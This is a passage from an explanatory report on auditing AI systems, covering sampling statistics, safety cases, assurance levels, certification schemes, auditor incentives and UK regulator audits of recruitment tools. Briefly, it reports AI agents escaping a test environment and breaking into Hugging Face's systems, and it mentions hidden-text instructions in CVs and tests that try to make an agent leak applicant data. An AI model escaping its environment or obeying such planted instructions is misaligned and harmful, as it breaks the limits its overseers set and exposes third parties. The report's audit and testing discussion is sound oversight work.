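The same calculation applies to the software's outputs. Suppose a failure means giving a readable CV a score of zero for no good reason. Running 2,995 CVs through the software is easy, but somebody has to judge whether each score is reasonable. If the checker spots only 80% of failures, 299 cases with no failures found rule out a failure rate of 1.25% rather than 1%.

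Cases that aren't independent cause a much bigger problem. Suppose the auditor writes 30 CVs and makes ten versions of each by changing the name and address. If the software treats all versions of a CV alike, the auditor has 30 independent cases rather than 300, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 9.5%. Approval records have the same weakness. If recruiters skip reviews on busy days, 59 rejections from three quiet days are closer to three independent cases than to 59.

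The test cases must also be representative of the cases the claim covers. If the vendor chooses the 59 files, the calculation is invalid. Even a random sample of ordinary CVs is little use for a claim about attacks, because attackers don't choose their CVs at random. An applicant who hides instructions in white text needs only one trick that works, and the 2,995 ordinary CVs may not contain it.

### When one run overstates reliability

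An AI model may also answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, or fail on a slightly different version of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times, and the paper used the results to calculate how often a model would get all four versions in a family right four times each.

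The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get all 16 answers in a family right, they averaged 86%. Some drop is inevitable because one wrong answer fails the whole family, but small differences between models also became large ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

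Repeating the same questions barely lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try and right four times in a row 97.5% of the time. If its errors had been random, the second figure would have been about 91.5%. It mostly failed the same few questions every time, so the testers learned little by asking them again. Its score fell to 92.4% only when it also had to answer the variants. Across all 18 models, though, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right only some of the time.

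An auditor with a fixed budget should usually spend more of it on new variants than on repeats, though a few repeats are needed to measure how erratic the model is. In most of the families where a leading model failed, it had trouble with only one of the four variants. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. An auditor who tested only one of those three would have thought the models were reliable.

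Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. If the retailer scores each applicant once and wants to know how many it misjudges, it needs single-try accuracy on representative applications. Consistency matters if the vendor claims that two applicants with equivalent CVs will get the same score.

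### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A random sample of scores, a version log and an interview can't be averaged into one figure. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each.

Suppose the vendor claims that over the next six months the software will wrongly give a zero to fewer than 1% of the people who use the accessible form. Its safety case might rest on four smaller claims:

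- The software reads the form correctly now. A random sample of 299 applications contained no wrongful zeros.
- The tested version is the live one. The hosting company's log and a rerun of recent applications both agree with this.
- Engineers test the form before every update. The auditor found a dated test for each of the last ten releases.
- If a fault gets through anyway, somebody will notice and suspend the software within a day. Staff did so when the auditor planted a fault without warning.

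The 299 clean cases in the sample support the main claim only for today, and only if the tested version is the live one. The release tests and the drill are the reason to expect the claim to hold for six months. Setting out the argument this way shows the reader what technical, process-led and governance-led evidence each contribute, and which missing piece would leave the conclusion unsupported.

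If the auditor is 95% sure of each of the four claims and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. The company usually writes the case and has an interest in its conclusion, so it may leave out a hazard that would be hard to address. For example, if nobody considered applicants who save the form halfway through and return the next day, the main claim could be false even with good evidence for all four supporting claims. An auditor therefore needs to look for missing hazards as well as check the evidence.

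Brundage and colleagues want researchers to develop safety cases for whole companies. They worry that auditors may examine a well-controlled public product and miss a riskier model that the company uses internally.

### Four levels for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each level combines a length of time with certain access and methods, and leaves the reader with certain things to take on trust:

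| Level | Time | Access | Main evidence | What the reader must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, and some internal information | The auditor's own tests, company statements and a few interviews | The company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records and staff across departments | Repeats of some of the company's tests, and checks that the tested model is the deployed one | The areas sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
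| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, and records of how the company uses its computing power | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access to systems, hardware and staff for several separate teams | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

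The level of assurance describes the strength of the conclusion, not whether it is favourable. In principle, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

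In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible, mainly because the auditor would have to show that the company was hiding nothing. An employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick or switch off a safeguard in moments, and ordinary records might not reveal either. Auditors would also need to rule out deception by the AI systems. Companies often have to keep secret the information that would reassure auditors. Cryptographers can sometimes prove a fact about private data without revealing the data, but these methods are still too slow to use at scale. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

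They call AAL-1 "limited assurance" and equate reasonable assurance with AAL-2, but the levels correspond only loosely. The accountants' levels depend on how much risk of being wrong about a particular claim the auditor accepts, whereas an AAL describes the work and the access. An auditor with the retailer's complete rejection log might give reasonable assurance that reviews took place with far less access to the model than AAL-2 involves. Months of grey-box testing, however, might not be enough for a positive opinion on a claim about very rare failures. An auditor who owes a regulator reasonable assurance, as under the EU's Digital Services Act, would therefore still have to justify it claim by claim.

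A numbered level can also suggest more precision than the methods have. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* criticizes AI Safety Levels, a different scale that matches a developer's safeguards to how dangerous its model might be, for open-ended definitions and numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. AALs have open-ended definitions too. AAL-1 involves "limited" red-teaming and AAL-2 "extensive" red-teaming, but neither term is quantified and no level has a stated error rate.

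Real audits may not fit the levels neatly either. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe how three outside researchers investigated the incident for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. They had less time and model access than AAL-1 calls for, but they worked inside the company and presumably saw non-public information, since OpenAI could remove it from their report. The table of levels has no rule for grading such a mixture.

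Brundage and colleagues largely concede the point about precision. They call the levels "preliminary sketches" and want an oversight body to define them more rigorously. In the meantime, they want audit reports to state the scope, reasoning and limitations alongside the level, and they list what an audit at each level can't detect. That list is probably more useful than the level itself, though a busy customer comparing two companies may look only at the level.

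They also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Two teams could separately audit the same company at AAL-1. They estimate this would add $300,000 to $600,000 to the cost of a single audit. If the teams disagreed about whether the company's safeguards worked, customers would have good reason to trust the label less.

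## What academic and industry frameworks are for

A university researcher and an accountancy firm could both audit the applicant-scoring software competently and still write very different reports, mostly because they work for different people. The researcher might show that the software marks applicants down for career breaks, publish the test so that others can repeat it, and give no opinion on the vendor's compliance. The firm might conclude that the vendor's controls worked from January to June, in a report that rejected applicants never see.

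| | Academic work | Industry work |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Researchers, usually on a grant or a university salary | The company under audit, or a customer or insurer that deals with it |
| Who reads the result | Other researchers, journalists, campaigners and lawmakers | Managers, boards, customers and insurers |
| Who sets the criteria | The researchers, who draw on law, ethics or earlier studies | The client and the auditor together, or the publisher of a standard |
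| What the reader gets | A finding or a method | Advice, a certificate or an auditor's opinion |

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) notes that audits by outsiders are typically voluntary. Early audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores gave campaigners evidence and led some companies to change their systems. *Addressing the regulatory gap* treats audits by researchers and civil society as a separate type and argues that AI oversight needs them.

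Academics seldom give a formal opinion because one reproducible fault is enough for a paper. An opinion that the software complies in all material respects requires agreed criteria and enough evidence to support the whole claim. Researchers usually can't get that evidence without the vendor's cooperation. Companies' own auditors have better access, but a vendor that pays for advice on improving its scoring system probably doesn't want to be told to abandon it. Ojewale and colleagues warn of audits that rule out such remedies, and of "audit washing", or false reassurance.

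An author's employer is only a rough guide to what a framework is for. Most of the people who developed SMACTR worked at Google, but they published it as research. Academics wrote capAI to help companies show that they comply with the law.

### Fourteen frameworks and three auditors

An early attempt to compare the two sources systematically was a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Sewandono (2023), in *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, searched two academic databases and narrowed about 2,000 documents down to 46 on auditing AI. These yielded nine frameworks, and references in the literature led to five more. Sewandono split the 14 frameworks into 595 questions and labelled each question by topic, sometimes with several labels. The shares below are averages across the frameworks in each group:

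| Origin | Frameworks | Average number of questions | Documentation | Human involvement | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 6 | 19 | 25% | 5% | 7% |
| Auditing or regulatory | 6 | 75 | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| Industry (AI developers) | 2 | 16 | 15% | 10% | 14% |

The academic frameworks tended to follow their authors' specialities. One that developed from sustainability reporting devoted 23% of its questions to indirect environmental effects, which most of the others left out. The auditing and regulatory frameworks were longer and broader, which Sewandono links to auditors' wish to ask every client the same questions so that their reports are comparable.

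The table makes the groups look more uniform than they are. The auditing and regulatory group combines public bodies, such as the Dutch Court of Audit, with professional associations. The Institute of Internal Auditors' framework had 24 questions and another association's had 14, both fewer than capAI's 40. The industry figure for fairness is even weaker evidence, because it is based on about five questions. OpenAI's framework had nine questions, so a single question on fairness counted as 11%.

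Sewandono also interviewed three auditors at one of the Big Four accountancy firms in the Netherlands, who said clients mainly wanted help managing stakeholders and reputation. One private client hoped to avoid an incident like one in the United States, while public bodies wanted to pre-empt questions about their algorithms. To a lesser extent, clients used the findings to improve their systems. Clients paid for the work and also had a say in the criteria, because the auditors agreed on the themes with them. The auditors then collected questions on those themes from several frameworks and asked the client for evidence on each.

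Each auditor had worked on about three AI engagements, so the interviews cover nine clients at most, far too few to estimate how common any motive is. Nobody interviewed the clients. Sewandono, who was an intern at the firm, warns that the auditors might overrate the value of their profession. But that bias would more likely lead them to exaggerate how much clients wanted to improve their systems, which makes their answer about reputation a little more believable. The interviews also took place before the EU adopted its AI Act, and some clients who once worried about press coverage may now worry more about compliance.

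### What larger studies of practitioners found

Larger studies confirm that early AI auditors lacked a common method. Costanza-Chock and co-authors surveyed 152 practitioners for a 2022 study. Ojewale and colleagues report that 62% of those surveyed used existing software tools, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two auditors could therefore run the same fairness software on the applicant scores and still disagree about which groups to compare or what counted as a failure.

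Schiff and co-authors interviewed 34 people who worked on AI ethics audits in seven countries. They reported in 2024 that these audits followed much the same stages as financial audits and concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, but often lacked external reporting and serious involvement by the people affected. This is consistent with the view that industry audits are done for management, although 34 interviews can't show what share of all audits had these gaps.

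Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms, and classified 390 auditing tools by the stage of an audit they supported. Many of the tools helped auditors evaluate a system or manage standards. Only 45 helped them discover harms, and tools for communicating results or pressing for changes were also much less common. Practitioners often adapted a tool or built one from scratch. They also had trouble getting good data that the audited company had not compromised.

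The researchers found many of the interviewees through their own networks, and about a quarter of the 35 took part in one group interview at a government agency. Only a few worked in law or consulting, so the study is better evidence about people who audit from inside or outside technology companies than about auditors at accountancy firms, such as Sewandono's three. Most of the tools were in English, and the researchers stopped collecting them in September 2023, so the count is weak evidence of what is available to auditors now.

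The shortage of tools for discovering harm matters because commercial auditors usually start from existing criteria. If no criterion mentions career breaks, an auditor can complete every test of hiring software without learning that it marks down applicants who have taken them. A researcher who talks to rejected applicants first is more likely to find out.

### ISACA's toolkit and credential

ISACA, an international association for IT auditors, sells an AI Audit Toolkit in response to the lack of a common method. The toolkit is a library of controls, each with suggested evidence and a way to assess the control. ISACA drew the controls from information-security standards, the EU's AI Act, Singapore's guidance on AI governance and catalogues of attacks on AI systems. It also linked each control to aspects of explainability that the UK's data-protection regulator had set out.

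Suppose a control requires the retailer to keep its AI inventory up to date. The managers who run the scoring software could use the toolkit's suggested evidence to build the inventory. Risk and compliance staff could use the same entry to write the policy, and internal auditors could use its assessment method to test operating effectiveness. Sharing the toolkit is efficient, but all three groups could miss a risk that it omits, so the auditors should add their own tests.

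ISACA also offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit, which covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. People with an active qualification as an information-systems auditor, internal auditor or certified public accountant (CPA) are eligible, according to *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*, a press release reposted by Data Centre Solutions. The credential shows that someone has studied the subject, but it gives no assurance about the systems they later audit. ISACA has a commercial interest in persuading auditors that they need the credential.

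### Pairing a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, launched a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with certification against AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents. The technical tests are repeated every quarter.

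Only the SOC 2 part includes an auditor's opinion. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, a SOC 2 examination covers a company's description of its system and its controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The company makes an assertion about these, and a licensed CPA gives an opinion on it. A Type 1 opinion covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 opinion also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, which is usually more useful to a customer.

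AIUC runs the technical tests for AIUC-1 and issues the certificate, while outside firms examine the company's controls. BSI, a standards and certification body that sells this service, checks governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, another provider, tells companies that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives them a head start on AIUC-1 because the two schemes' controls overlap, particularly in governance and data security.

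Suppose the vendor turns its scoring software into an agent that also emails applicants and books interviews. A CPA could check a sample of the year's software changes for approvals and give an opinion on whether the approval control worked. A tester could send the agent messages designed to make it reveal another applicant's details. If it revealed nothing, that would be useful evidence about the attacks the tester tried, but the CPA's opinion would not cover that test. Neither result would show that women and men get fair scores, unless the criteria included that claim and somebody tested it.

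Quarterly retesting improves on an annual audit because agents change so often, but an update released the day after a test could still run untested for about three months. The criteria can change too. Ten days after the launch, Umesh (2026) reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA was consulting the public on revisions to the SOC 2 criteria. Customers who compare reports from different years will have to check which edition each auditor used.

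AIUC's combination of roles deserves some caution, because it publishes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, the bodies that accredit certifiers are separate from the standard's publisher. The Big Four firm KPMG has had one of its agent systems certified against AIUC-1 and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. Companies that have to follow a standard often help write it. Their experience is useful, but they also have an interest in requirements they can meet.

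Most public descriptions of the scheme come from firms that earn money from it. They are good evidence of what the firms offer, but not of whether certified agents are safer. As an insurer, AIUC is unusually well placed to find out, because it could compare claims involving certified and uncertified agents that do similar work.

### Who should qualify auditors and write their standards

A White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet this commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements. Even so, the accord does leave a gap, and there is disagreement about who should fill it.

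One option is to leave it to the market. Customers and insurers could learn which auditors to trust, and new firms could try new methods without waiting for permission. This works best when buyers find out quickly that an audit was bad, but the retailer might never find out, because the people its software wrongly rejects work elsewhere. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) also warns that traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital are shaping the field, and urges researchers to ask whose idea of auditing they are adopting.

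Professional accounting bodies want their members to audit AI systems. They have a serious case, because accountants already have rules on independence and competence and can lose their licence for breaking them. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), a press release for a joint paper with the AICPA, describes Canada's chartered accountants as "uniquely positioned" to close the trust gap, but it also promotes the profession. Deloitte, EY and PwC are developing AI assurance services, which Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* calls a significant new source of revenue.

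Knowing how to sample approval records doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a language model behaves deceptively. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically competent to assess every part of an AI system. A scheme that required audit qualifications would exclude many of the researchers who developed the technical tests. The obvious answer is to qualify teams, as the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers already do, and to name the person responsible for each part of the conclusion.

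The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance keeps the private market but tries to raise its quality. It favours professional certification for individual auditors as a first step, and plans a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills they need. Accrediting firms would come later, because the standards it depends on are not yet mature. This order seems sensible, since a government can describe the skills of a good auditor before people agree on every test. But while certification is voluntary, a vendor that wants an easy audit can hire an uncertified auditor.

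*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues for a permanent body to keep audit standards up to date. It distinguishes standards for AI systems, which set out what a system must do, from audit standards, which set out how an auditor should examine it. Its main argument is that fixed standards for AI go out of date too quickly. Within a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to read images and a link to an image generator. Auditors who had checked earlier models for their expected uses did not foresee AutoGPT, which used several copies of a model to carry out multi-step plans.

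They also argue that standards written by industry lack credibility and that regulation tends to become a static barrier. As precedents, they cite aviation, nuclear power, medicines and financial accounting, where independent bodies maintain the standards. A board for AI would cover companies' development practices and safety culture, as well as tests of finished models. It would also involve the public and other affected groups continuously, whereas a company can consult them just once.

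There is a strong case for having somebody maintain audit standards, but it is less clear that a new board would be quick or independent. Many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them, so the board would need their help while trying not to depend on them. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industries have captured regulators and standards in other fields, and that inconsistent national rules for medicines have added cost and harmed consumers. Several competing boards for AI could cause similar problems. A board would also need the power to inspect auditors' work, because even a good standard does little if nobody checks that auditors follow it.

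### When the client pays the auditor

Critics of commercial audits object that clients choose lenient auditors, so auditors become lenient to win work. Even a well-qualified auditor who follows a good standard can want to keep a client. Raji and colleagues point to clear precedents in other fields, where auditors were compromised by who selected, paid or employed them. The best-known case is the energy company Enron. Sewandono recounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts while aware of practices that hid billions of dollars of debt.

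A vendor can shop for a favourable audit even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a vendor's scoring software is a borderline case, and each auditor has a 30% chance of judging that it passes. If the vendor sounds out five auditors who judge independently, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and the vendor can hire that auditor. Accounting researchers call this opinion shopping, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* cites work on companies that use it to avoid an unfavourable opinion. Requiring the vendor to disclose every auditor it approached would at least let readers see that it had happened.

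Auditors usually reply that their reputation is worth more than any one client. They have a point, since two of the three Dutch auditors thought their firm's name added value to its reports, and approving a disastrous system would damage that name. But Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, and that risk had not stopped it from approving the accounts. Reputation is an even weaker safeguard for AI audits that stay confidential, because outsiders can't connect a later failure to the auditor who missed it.

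Another response is to separate auditing from consulting, so that an auditor isn't judging its own advice or protecting a larger consulting contract. After Enron, US law barred auditors from selling consulting and certain other services to the companies they audit. PwC UK (2025) describes its formal assurance over AI controls as distinct from its advisory services. Separation removes one conflict of interest, but the client still pays the audit fee and can change auditors.

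The most convincing reply is to change who chooses and pays the auditors. Duflo and co-authors tested this in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

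This is strong evidence that the arrangement matters, although it can't show which of the changes mattered most. It also may not apply fully to AI, because a second inspector can remeasure the same chimney, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a model is fair. Rechecking would work best where the auditor reports a number that somebody else can recalculate, such as an impact ratio.

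Insurers have a different incentive, since they lose money if they insure a system that fails. An insurer that certifies its own customers' systems therefore has a reason to test them properly, but also a reason to approve them, because each certificate can bring in a premium. The insurer also only has to worry about losses it would pay for, and it pays nothing when a system rejects an applicant who never learns why and never sues.

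The retailer could avoid part of the problem by hiring the auditor itself. It wants to know whether the vendor's claims are true before it renews the contract, so it has less reason to prefer a lenient auditor. It might still want leniency about its own use of the scores, because a bad finding there could expose it to legal claims.

Academic researchers don't depend on the vendor's fees, but they have their own incentives. A paper that finds serious discrimination is easier to publish than one that finds none, and a researcher who runs many tests may be tempted to report only the striking results. But if the researcher publishes the test, others can rerun it, whereas a reader who doubts an accountancy firm's clean opinion usually can't get the evidence behind it.

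## What regulators and public auditors ask for in their guidance

A data-protection regulator can demand a vendor's records, and a national audit office can inspect a ministry's files, even if the organisation objects. Few academic or commercial auditors can do either. But most of what public bodies publish about auditing AI is guidance rather than law, and it is easy to misread because it serves three purposes.

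Some guidance explains how organisations can comply with a law, and some sets out what inspectors should examine. The rest, such as the UK government's primer *Introduction to AI assurance*, offers voluntary good practice. The sentence "keep a log of every change to the software" could appear in all three kinds. In the first, it might mean that a vendor without a log could be breaking the law; in the second, that an inspector should ask for the log; and in the third, that keeping one is advisable.

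The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), drafted its *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* for consultation, intending it to help organisations manage risk and to support the ICO's own investigators. Some respondents couldn't tell whether they were reading best practice or the ICO's interpretation of the law. They also found it confusing that inspectors would use "best practice" to judge compliance.

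### What the ICO expects of organisations

If the retailer and the vendor of the applicant-scoring software are both in the UK, both have duties under the UK GDPR, the country's main data-protection law, because they handle applicants' personal data. The ICO's guidance shows how the regulator is likely to interpret those duties, but doesn't add to them.

According to the ICO's *New data protection audit framework launched* (2024), organisations can assess themselves with nine toolkits, including one on AI. The AI toolkit's section *Governance and accountability in AI* lists controls, the legal risk of not having each one, ways to meet the ICO's expectations, and further options. For software updates, the ICO expects organisations to log every change, plan releases in advance and make sure clients understand what a change means in practice. To meet these expectations, the vendor whose March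 update marked down part-time work would have had to tell the retailer about the change before applicants noticed its effects.

The toolkit also tells organisations to run internal audits of their AI systems and to employ an external auditor for "independent assurance (or certification)". The control sheets that ICO auditors use, which the regulator released under freedom of information law, contain almost the same words. This overlap is sensible because companies should know what inspectors will look for. But the toolkit doesn't specify how much assurance the external auditor should give. The retailer could tick this item by hiring a firm for either a two-day review of its policies or a six-month examination.

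The ICO's guidance will soon carry more legal weight. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases (*The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice*, 2026). The ICO is still collecting material for the code. Rijo reports that it asked companies about the security of AI agents, the logs they keep and who is legally responsible for the data (*UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

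### How the ICO audits an AI system

The ICO mostly audits organisations that agree to be audited, and it does not charge them. It can also force an audit by issuing an assessment notice under the Data Protection Act 2018. The ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual* reserves these notices for organisations whose use of data poses a high risk or that repeatedly fail to meet the requirements.

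Before a consensual audit, the ICO and the organisation agree on the scope, which can include up to 13 areas, such as governance, statistical accuracy, discrimination and bias, security, and human review. The auditors ask for policies, technical specifications, risk registers and data protection impact assessments (written analyses of the risks to the people whose data a system uses). They then interview staff, watch processes in operation and, where appropriate, test controls or analyse data. The audit is mainly governance-led and process-led, though it can include some technical work.

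The inspection usually lasts three to five days. The ICO warns that such a short examination of a system that handles a lot of personal data "cannot be deemed to be conclusive". The organisation gets a detailed report with recommendations ranked from low priority to urgent, and has to accept, partially accept or reject each one. The public gets only an executive summary. The ICO reserves the right to take enforcement action if it finds serious non-compliance, but expects to do so rarely.

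Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, criticise the ICO's guide for lacking detail about how to audit an AI system. They contrast it with a checklist from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators. The Board asks auditors to inspect a system in its real setting, with the data it uses and the people it affects. The criticism is slightly harsh, because the ICO's guide explains the audit process to organisations rather than teaching auditors how to do the work. Still, an outsider would struggle to repeat an ICO audit from it.

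The ICO normally gives each area one of four assurance ratings:

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | Procedures are in place and deliver compliance, with little left to improve |
| Reasonable | There is some scope for improvement |
| Limited | There is considerable scope for improvement |
| Very limited | There is a substantial risk of non-compliance, and the organisation must act immediately |

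The ICO's ratings describe how well an organisation is doing, whereas an accountant's assurance terms describe how far readers can rely on the conclusion. An accountant who gives limited assurance on the vendor's bias controls has done restricted checks and found nothing wrong, but an ICO auditor who gives them a limited rating has found quite a lot wrong, perhaps on excellent evidence. A vendor that advertises "limited assurance" could therefore be reporting a weak pass or a poor result.

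In the year to April 2023, the ICO gave 12 high, 33 reasonable, 12 limited and 2 very limited ratings. These don't measure how well organisations manage AI, because the ICO's AI work that year was among its "bespoke" engagements, some of which it didn't rate. The ICO also picks organisations partly because they look risky.

The ICO's template for AI audits, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, states that the purpose is to provide "independent assurance" to the Commissioner and the organisation. It also states that the report is solely for the organisation's use, may not cover everything that needs improving, and should not be compared with other ICO reports. A retailer choosing between two vendors therefore shouldn't assume that the one with better ICO ratings has the safer product.

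### The 2024 audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO carried out voluntary audits of companies that develop or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), covers tools much like the applicant-scoring software, but leaves out generative AI and the analysis of biometric data.

The auditors reviewed policies, design documents and management information, and interviewed privacy and technical staff. Their published list of methods doesn't include running applications through the tools. They could therefore learn that a company had never tested its tool's accuracy, but not what a test would have found.

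They still found serious problems. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One provider hadn't formally tested its tool before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random". Another promised to delete profiles after a year, but restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. Others tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters who used their tools.

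Many providers did check for bias, often against the same minimum impact ratio of 0.80 as the retailer's policy. But several guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and the ICO concluded that such guesses aren't accurate enough for this purpose. Random errors in the guesses make groups look more alike than they are. For example, if equal numbers of men and women apply and the software selects 30% of the men and 22.5% of the women, the true ratio is 0.75. If the vendor guesses sex from names and misclassifies 15% of each group, regardless of who was selected, the apparent rates become 28.9% and 23.6%. The ratio rises to 0.82, and the software passes.

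The ICO issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations and partially accepted the other 3%. However, accepting a recommendation takes a company little effort until it has to carry it out.

The ICO's accounts of the follow-up to its audits don't quite match. In its outcomes report, the ICO wrote that it had followed up with "certain organisations" that had significant outstanding risks, and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations. In its press announcement, the ICO (2024) wrote that it had "confirmed that its recommended actions were implemented", but one audited company quoted there was still "actively working to implement" its actions. The weaker claim, in the outcomes report, is safer to rely on. The published figures don't show how many of the 296 recommendations led to a finished change, or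 whether any tool became fairer.

The ICO next looked at employers. Its *Recruitment rewired* draws on conversations with more than 30 employers that took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, and the ICO says this was not an audit. It concluded that many employers probably let software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, even where they believed the software only supported a recruiter. Candidates subject to such decisions have extra legal protections, including the right to challenge the decision and have a person review it.

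The retailer could easily have this problem if its recruiters clear hundreds of rejections in minutes, so whether its review rule works in practice can determine which legal rules apply. In *Key findings*, the ICO treats simple yes-or-no screening differently, because a fixed rule (such as requiring the right to work in the UK) involves no analysis of the candidate. On that reasoning, the retailer's old keyword filter might fall outside the rules on automated decisions, even if it rejects more people than the scoring software.

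Many of the employers hadn't fully assessed whether their outcomes were biased, though a few ran regular reviews. The ICO didn't examine outcomes either. It wrote to 16 organisations that were probably using automated decisions, and all of them committed to act on its recommendations (ICO, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, 2026). It now suggests that employers consider reviewing their tools for bias every month. Ten AI developers made a similar promise to improve how they protect personal data (Burt, *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*, 2026). These commitments won't be evidence of better practice until someone checks whether they were kept.

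### Guidance for government auditors

Most countries have a supreme audit institution, an independent office that examines how the government spends public money and reports to parliament. These offices need to audit AI because governments use it to assess benefit claims, detect fraud and direct police patrols. In 2020, the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint white paper on auditing machine-learning algorithms. On its page *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes the paper as the first internationally agreed one of its kind.

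The white paper is an example of guidance for inspectors. Its audit catalogue is written for auditors who know some statistics but aren't machine-learning experts. It starts from risks and suggests what to examine and how to test it. One of the main risks is that developers concentrate on a numerical measure of performance and neglect fairness, transparency and legal compliance. Auditors interview staff and examine documentation, and may also need to read code, analyse data and run software.

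The white paper has no legal force, and an audit office's right to see a ministry's files comes from national law. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in the journal of INTOSAI, the international association of audit offices, says auditors will usually examine AI in a performance audit, which asks whether a programme works well, or a compliance audit, which asks whether it follows the rules. These audits typically end in findings and recommendations to the government rather than a certificate for the algorithm. The UK's National Audit Office had few chances to use the method at first because, as it reported in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, it wasn't coming across many cases in which public bodies used machine learning to make decisions.

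The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an AI accountability framework in June 2021. Its 31 practices cover governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, GAO suggests questions for the auditor to ask and procedures for checking the answers. Agencies can also use the framework as guidance when they build AI systems.

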